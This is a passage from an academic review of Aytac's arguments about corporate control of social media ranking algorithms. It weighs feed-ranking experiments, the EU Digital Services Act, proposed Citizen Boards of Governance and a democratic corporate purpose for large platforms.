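*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X (formerly Twitter). *Science* published the experiment in 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, they moved these posts down in some feeds and added more of them to others. Among 1,256 participants, those who saw fewer of these posts became about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on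 a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and others added reliable news or content that appealed to both parties. Taken together, they narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. This effect is small, though it equals roughly two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. The researchers found no change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence.

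In both experiments the researchers tested rankings of their own design. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the company's ranking as it stood in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks and found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right on several current issues. For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have the same policy priorities as Republicans. They also began to follow more conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the same accounts.

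That last result fits Aytac's account of t1 and t2 fairly well, since what the algorithm shows at one time affects what people see later, even after it is gone. The comparison is imperfect because users who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect was also on opinions rather than on how people argue.

Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* is closer to Aytac's subject. It reports an experiment in which hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks made users' own posts less toxic. Hiding the posts also reduced the time users spent on the sites and the number of advertisements they saw, which supports the first two stages of Aytac's argument. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), a study of 715 American users found that X's algorithm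 tends to promote posts that make people angry. But engagement and hostility don't always go together. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit and slightly increased it on X.

Stahl, in *Taking the Public Sphere Seriously*, says that neo-republican accounts such as Aytac's don't rest on any empirical claims about bad outcomes. This is true of his argument about moderation, which requires only that companies can remove posts and that citizens can't leave without serious loss. His argument about curation also needs evidence that ranking *can* change how people deal with one another. The experiments provide some, though the effects are small. They give much less support to the stronger claim that the companies' present algorithms are polarizing citizens. Aytac may even have conceded too much in 2022, because if domination is a capacity,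 a company that could push any user into an echo chamber dominates all of them, including those it doesn't push into one.

Aytac's reply about small harms is the most open to challenge, because it depends on society-wide effects that experiments on scattered individuals can't easily detect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that a chronological feed makes debate on X less segregated, an effect that appears only when the network is studied as a whole. This work makes Aytac's reply plausible, but it is far from established.

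### Three further charges

Stahl also objects that Aytac's focus on individual users obscures the domination of the public as a whole, including citizens who never use social media. The later article, *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, comes closer to this concern. It starts from the principle that no political, social or economic elite should control how the public sphere functions. Deliberative democrats, republicans and realists could all accept this principle, so the argument no longer depends on Pettit. It is also narrower, covering only how the largest social networks and search engines rank and recommend content, not how they handle users' data.

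Aytac's first charge is that a few companies decide for everyone which conception of political equality prevails, although the question is politically contested. Suppose an algorithm promotes emotional posts, and one political camp writes more of them. This may be fair on a procedural view of equality, because the same rule applies to everyone, but it is unfair on a view that looks at outcomes, because one camp gets more attention. An algorithm that mirrors users' existing preferences isn't neutral either. It represents current opinion accurately, but it makes it harder for a minority to become a majority later. Aytac cites research in which Twitter's personalised feed often favoured right-wing parties, and other research in which YouTube's recommendations reduced partisan bias, but the charge doesn't depend on either finding.

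In *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, Patberg (2025) argues that theorists should decide what social media platforms are for before redesigning them. Platforms can be used for information, deliberation, activism, voting or representation, and a design that suits one of these may not suit another. Patberg argues that the main aim should be to help people outside the centre of politics influence decisions made there.

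The second charge is that platforms influence which stories the press covers and how it frames them. Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of news sites' external traffic in 2017, so publishers that depend on advertising have to guess what the algorithms will favour. When Facebook gave priority to posts from friends and family in 2016, news outlets lost much of their visibility. When platforms favour video, newsrooms may spend money on it that could have paid for wider coverage. Newspapers always had to please their readers, but that pressure came from millions of people, whereas now a few companies set the conditions for success. Aytac adds that non-profit outlets need online visibility too, and that many journalists say their professional principles still guide them. More recently, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations were about 58% less common in X's algorithmic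 feed than in the chronological one.

The third charge is that corporate control of algorithms deprives citizens of a tool they could use against politicians and the wealthy as well as against the companies. Aytac distinguishes the *visibility* of people and groups from *attention* to issues. Political scientists have long argued that the powerful win some conflicts by keeping an issue off the agenda. Algorithms are very good at directing attention, so citizens who controlled them could raise issues that elites would prefer to avoid.

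This charge is more speculative than the other two, since it assumes that citizens would want to use algorithms in this way. The article still relies heavily on it. Breaking up the companies would disperse their power, but the algorithms would remain privately owned, and citizens would be no closer to having them for their own use.

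## Two proposals for democratic control: citizen boards and a new corporate purpose

Aytac sees a dilemma in the design of social networks. Citizens need large shared spaces where they can argue and organise, but someone has to design those spaces and decide how to sort what people post, which gives the designer concentrated power over public opinion. Splitting a network into smaller ones disperses that power but loses much of the network's value to democracy, which comes partly from how many people use it. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac looks for a body that could design a shared space without belonging to any political or economic elite.

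### Break-ups, markets and governments

Aytac's main objection to breaking up the largest companies is that smaller networks connect fewer people. Jack Balkin, an American legal scholar, welcomes some fragmentation, because communities with different rules about speech add to diversity. In *What is the Point of Social Media?*, Aytac agrees that such communities are valuable but replies that they need common infrastructure where they can meet and form a wider public. This doesn't fully answer reformers who, as Patberg reports, want many small platforms with a single sign-on and technical links between them, so that people could reach one another without all using one company's service. Aytac worries that decentralised networks with different rules would favour small communities over a shared public. This prediction about how people would behave may be right, but Aytac offers little evidence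 for it.

Another option is a market in algorithms, in which users choose their own ranking. Aytac took this idea fairly seriously in 2022, when users could choose only between a few orderings, such as by date or popularity. A real market might have shifted power away from the companies. The objection, both then and later, was that if everyone picks a private ranking, citizens lose the common awareness of public affairs that they need to act together. The feed experiments don't test this objection, since most measured feelings between supporters of different parties rather than what people still know in common.

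Government control would keep the public sphere undivided, but Aytac thinks it could be as dangerous as corporate control. Politicians want to keep their jobs, companies lobby them, and citizens use the public sphere to hold them to account. If politicians decided what citizens see, they could influence how citizens judge them. Ordinary regulation is also weak because it leaves companies a lot of discretion, as Aytac had already pointed out in *Digital Domination*.

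The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a test of both claims. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one ranking not based on profiling the user. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest services must assess the risks they pose to civic discourse and elections and take reasonable steps to reduce them, such as changing their algorithms. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

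The Act does much more than list prohibitions. But each company writes its own risk assessment and proposes its own remedies, which supports Aytac's point about discretion. The Act gives less support to the fear of government control. A regulator that can demand changes to a ranking gains some influence over it, but the Commission doesn't choose what people see. Aytac's criticism about discretion applies to loose laws and his criticism about government control to strict ones, and the case for citizen boards depends on there being no workable law in between.

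### The Citizen Boards of Governance

Aytac proposes a Citizen Board of Governance for each of the largest companies, made up of randomly selected citizens with binding authority over its algorithms. Other theorists had suggested similar councils in brief, but Aytac works out the details:

- Each company has its own board of 51 citizens, which operates within one country.
- Members serve for three years. A third of the board changes every year, so newcomers can learn from older members and don't have to rely on experts for everything.
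- The lottery is stratified, which means that the organisers divide the population into groups and draw members from each. Aytac wants adequate representation of the platform's users and of important demographic groups.
- Service is voluntary, and the pay is substantial so that it doesn't attract only the wealthy.
- Ten experts, from fields such as software engineering, law, applied ethics and social science, advise each board. The country's ten largest political parties name one each. The experts train the citizens, answer their questions and make sure that the lottery is honest.

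Aytac wants parties to appoint the experts so that the committee has a mix of political views and no party captures it. This is the oddest part of the design, because the proposal is meant to keep politicians away from the public sphere, yet it lets them choose the people who train the citizens and supervise the lottery. In a two-party system such as the United States, parties that hardly anyone votes for would appoint most of the ten experts.

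A board can oversee what the company's directors do with algorithms, freeze an algorithm already in use, veto a new one, and introduce or modify one itself. Few members could write an algorithm, so they would use the last of these powers by commissioning the work:

1. The board describes the ranking it wants in terms of effects that people can observe.
2. It chooses a team from a university, a research institute or the company itself, under the ordinary rules for public contracts. The public and the company share the cost.
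3. The company's directors have a legal duty to cooperate with the team.
4. The board supervises the project, which is also open to journalists and to public hearings.

Aytac puts the boards inside the companies because outside overseers tend to react too late and companies can withhold information from them as a commercial secret.

To keep the experts from taking over, Aytac adapts Zeynep Pamuk's adversarial hearings, in which rival experts confront each other. If a company's engineers say that whether a ranking favours creators from certain groups is a purely technical question, the board can make them defend this against other experts, and citizens can see who reasons clearly and who leaves things out. A board can call a hearing at any time and must hold one each term to set its agenda. Campaign groups that collect enough signatures can send representatives. Feminists, for instance, could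 bring their complaint that Google's ranking makes abortion services hard to find. The board has a formal duty to relate its agenda to what it hears.

The board must also justify its decisions in public and explain why the algorithm in question has more than a negligible effect on democratic communication. Courts can review that explanation and strike down decisions that violate free speech or discriminate against protected groups, but they can't rule on whether a decision is good for democracy.

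Aytac expects citizens to choose algorithms differently from users, but doesn't promise that they would choose better ones. A smoker may want a cigarette and still support a smoking ban. Similarly, someone who spends every evening on a personalised feed might, as a board member, vote to make it less personalised.

### What 51 seats can represent

Aytac admits that 51 people are too few to represent a country accurately, but chooses this number because larger groups are harder to coordinate. If the lottery were purely random, a group making up 2% of the population would have about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 51) of getting no seat on a board. Across five boards, with 255 seats in total, the chance of getting no seat on any of them would fall to about 0.6%.

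Aytac also points out that the sampling improves when one counts all the boards together. But each board governs only its own company, so a seat on Google's board does not help a group that has none on Facebook's. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the five boards has no member from the group is about 89%.

Stratifying the lottery solves this only for the groups that the organisers choose as strata. With 51 seats, they can't reserve places for many small groups, so choosing the strata is a political decision. A group without a seat could still send someone to the agenda hearing, but that person couldn't vote.

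### Expertise, shareholders and accountability

If citizens can't judge the code, the people who write it may end up making the policy. Aytac replies that citizens can judge results, such as whether an algorithm is equally accurate for different protected groups. This works for effects that are easy to measure on the platform itself, but less well for polarization, which Aytac lists as a possible topic for the boards. Stray and colleagues needed a six-month experiment to detect a small change, and a board would depend on experts to run and interpret such a study.

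Some algorithms are also so complex that nobody can explain how they reach a particular result. Aytac seems right to answer that this is a problem for anyone who tries to govern them, including the companies' own directors, and that citizens can legitimately decide how much effectiveness to give up for a system people can understand.

Another objection comes from the company law doctrine of shareholder primacy, which holds that a corporation exists to make money for its shareholders. Aytac replies that legal scholars disagree about the doctrine and that some doubt courts always follow it. Under the rival concession theory, companies get their legal privileges from the state, which can expect public benefits in return. The law could also create a special category for companies with this much influence over public debate. These replies show that the boards are legally possible, but directors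 who still had to maximise profit would have a strong reason to obstruct a board that could veto their algorithms.

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, objects to giving randomly selected assemblies the power to make policy, because voters can't hold them to account. Lafont doesn't oppose all such assemblies and, according to Patberg, has recommended them as a response to the ills of social media. Aytac replies that the boards would take power from unelected private companies, not from elected institutions. They would also hear from a wide range of citizens and reduce the political influence of wealth, which would give them some legitimacy of their own.

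This argument is convincing if the alternative is the present situation. But a parliament that could create the boards could also create a regulator answerable to elected politicians, and Lafont's objection still applies when the boards are compared with that regulator. Aytac then has to rely on the claim that politicians can't be trusted with control over visibility. The lottery also gives less protection against lobbying than Aytac suggests. Lobbyists can't influence the draw, but they can find out who was selected, and a member nearing the end of a term may be open to a job offer.

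### A democratic purpose for the company

In the 2025 article, Aytac addresses the source of the conflict with directors by proposing to change the corporate purpose they serve. He argues that once a social media company is large enough to matter to public debate, the law should require it to "create and maintain a free, egalitarian, and democratic public sphere".

The idea builds on the work of Colin Mayer, an economist who argues that reform should start from the question of why a business exists. Regulation mostly prohibits certain conduct, whereas a purpose would also guide directors in cases the rules don't cover. Aytac thinks a new purpose might also last longer than regulation. A scandal creates a brief opportunity for reform before public attention moves on and lobbying begins. Rules that need regular updating then lose their effect, but a company with a new purpose and new decision-makers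 could keep pursuing that purpose without constant outside pressure.

Mayer prefers precise purposes, but Aytac keeps this one broad because a narrow purpose would favour one view of democracy over the others. Verifying users' identities, for example, makes them more accountable but may silence people who feel safe only when they are anonymous. The people who govern the company would have to debate such trade-offs. The purpose would still stop a company from treating disinformation on its platform as outside its responsibility, or from reducing freedom to the consumer's freedom to enjoy the service. Aytac also wants to leave room for art, hobbies and subcultures, since a platform devoted entirely to politics would impose one idea of the good life on everyone.

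Companies could still seek profit, but only as a means, and no amount of it could justify a substantial loss of democratic quality. Directors would owe their legal duties to the company's purpose rather than its shareholders. They could reject a profitable ranking because it showed people too narrow a range of views.

Aytac argues that citizens should enforce these duties, adapting a theory that economists normally use to defend shareholder control. According to this theory, workers and suppliers have contracts that fix what they receive, while shareholders get whatever is left over. Shareholders therefore bear the risk of bad management and have the best reason to monitor it. Aytac applies the same reasoning to political risk. When a platform damages public debate, shareholders and employees may still make money from it, but citizens lose and get nothing in return. Citizens can't protect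 themselves by contract either, because nobody has a precise measure of things like protection from manipulation. Aytac suggests that citizens' representatives might have the exclusive right to sue directors who depart from the company's purpose, or the right to appoint more directors than any other group.

The analogy supports giving citizens a say better than it supports expecting them to use it well. A large shareholder can make a lot of money by removing a bad manager, but a citizen who does so gets only a tiny share of a healthier public sphere, and would get the same share if someone else did the work. Citizens are also partisans, and some benefit from a feed that favours their side. Aytac accepts that civic virtue is not guaranteed, and relies on rules of deliberation, legal duties and court review to encourage it.

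### Rival reforms

James Muldoon's platform socialism combines social ownership of digital assets, workplace democracy, and decision-making by everyone affected. Aytac is sympathetic, but argued in 2024 that its reliance on elections would favour people with money and connections. A second criticism, made in 2025, is that the groups in charge might agree on something bad for democracy. Employees want their company to do well and users want entertainment, so both might be happy with a platform that neglects public debate. If the company had a democratic purpose, each group would have to show how its demands serve the public sphere. Aytac concedes that people can learn to present their interests in those terms, so the purpose would probably stop only the most blatant demands.

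Rutger Claassen, who led the Utrecht project on corporations, would add limits to the pursuit of profit, including a duty not to dominate. Aytac has three objections to limits of this kind:

- Nobody can measure democratic quality well enough to set a minimum, so profit would tend to win.
- It is much easier to show that a policy is *compatible with* democracy than that democracy *requires* it, so limits leave more room for self-serving arguments.
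- A company that only had to reach a minimum would have no incentive to invent better tools for public debate.

The point about compatibility is the most persuasive. The measurement problem also affects Aytac's own proposal, since a court that can't tell whether a platform has fallen below a minimum will struggle to tell whether its directors are serving democracy. The point about invention is weaker because of how the companies would raise money. Aytac expects companies with a democratic purpose to leave shareholder capitalism and borrow instead, perhaps at subsidised rates. But a study that Aytac quotes in support found that credit markets promote incremental innovation and hold back more substantive innovation, which new democratic tools might need.

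Markus Patberg argues in *The democratic purpose of social media* that reform should serve a more specific purpose, which is to empower civil society to challenge political elites. Patberg cites, as part of the evidence, the reaction to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, when many people seemed to feel that they were losing a shared civic space, even though Twitter had always been a business. Patberg proposes more modest means than Aytac does: regulation that protects whatever already helps civil society, and better conditions for new grassroots platforms. Aytac would probably accept empowering civil society as one interpretation of the democratic purpose, but not as the only one. Patberg could reply that different democratic aims need different designs, so a purpose that excludes none of them gives designers little direction.

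Aytac's two proposals seem to have attracted little published criticism, though there is a wider debate about citizens' assemblies. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats random selection and deliberation as the dominant approach in research on AI and democracy, but a limited one. These ideas have inspired AI companies to fund research, the essay notes, but that is a much smaller commitment than accepting a board that can veto a product.

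### From users to citizens

Aytac's view of who should govern platforms has changed. In a footnote to *Digital Domination*, Aytac preferred to let a platform's users in each country govern it, rather than all citizens, which avoided having to explain who would represent everyone else. Non-users who wanted a say could sign up, but the drawback is that people who objected to Facebook would have to join it to vote on how it is run.

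By 2024, Aytac had given control to all citizens, because they have comparable interests in the public sphere, and left users' interests in their data to separate bodies. This also answers Stahl's objection about people who never use social media. In 2025 he kept citizens in charge but gave them a duty to the company's democratic purpose, because he worried that they might otherwise act as consumers. The earlier smoking example relied on the assumption that people would set aside their consumer preferences when making policy.

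It isn't clear how the two proposals fit together. Aytac limited the 2024 boards to algorithms because handling several issues at once would overwhelm non-specialists, and suggested that other boards might take on other functions later. The 2025 proposal would have citizens enforce the purpose of the whole company, which is probably too much for a single assembly if the earlier limit was necessary.
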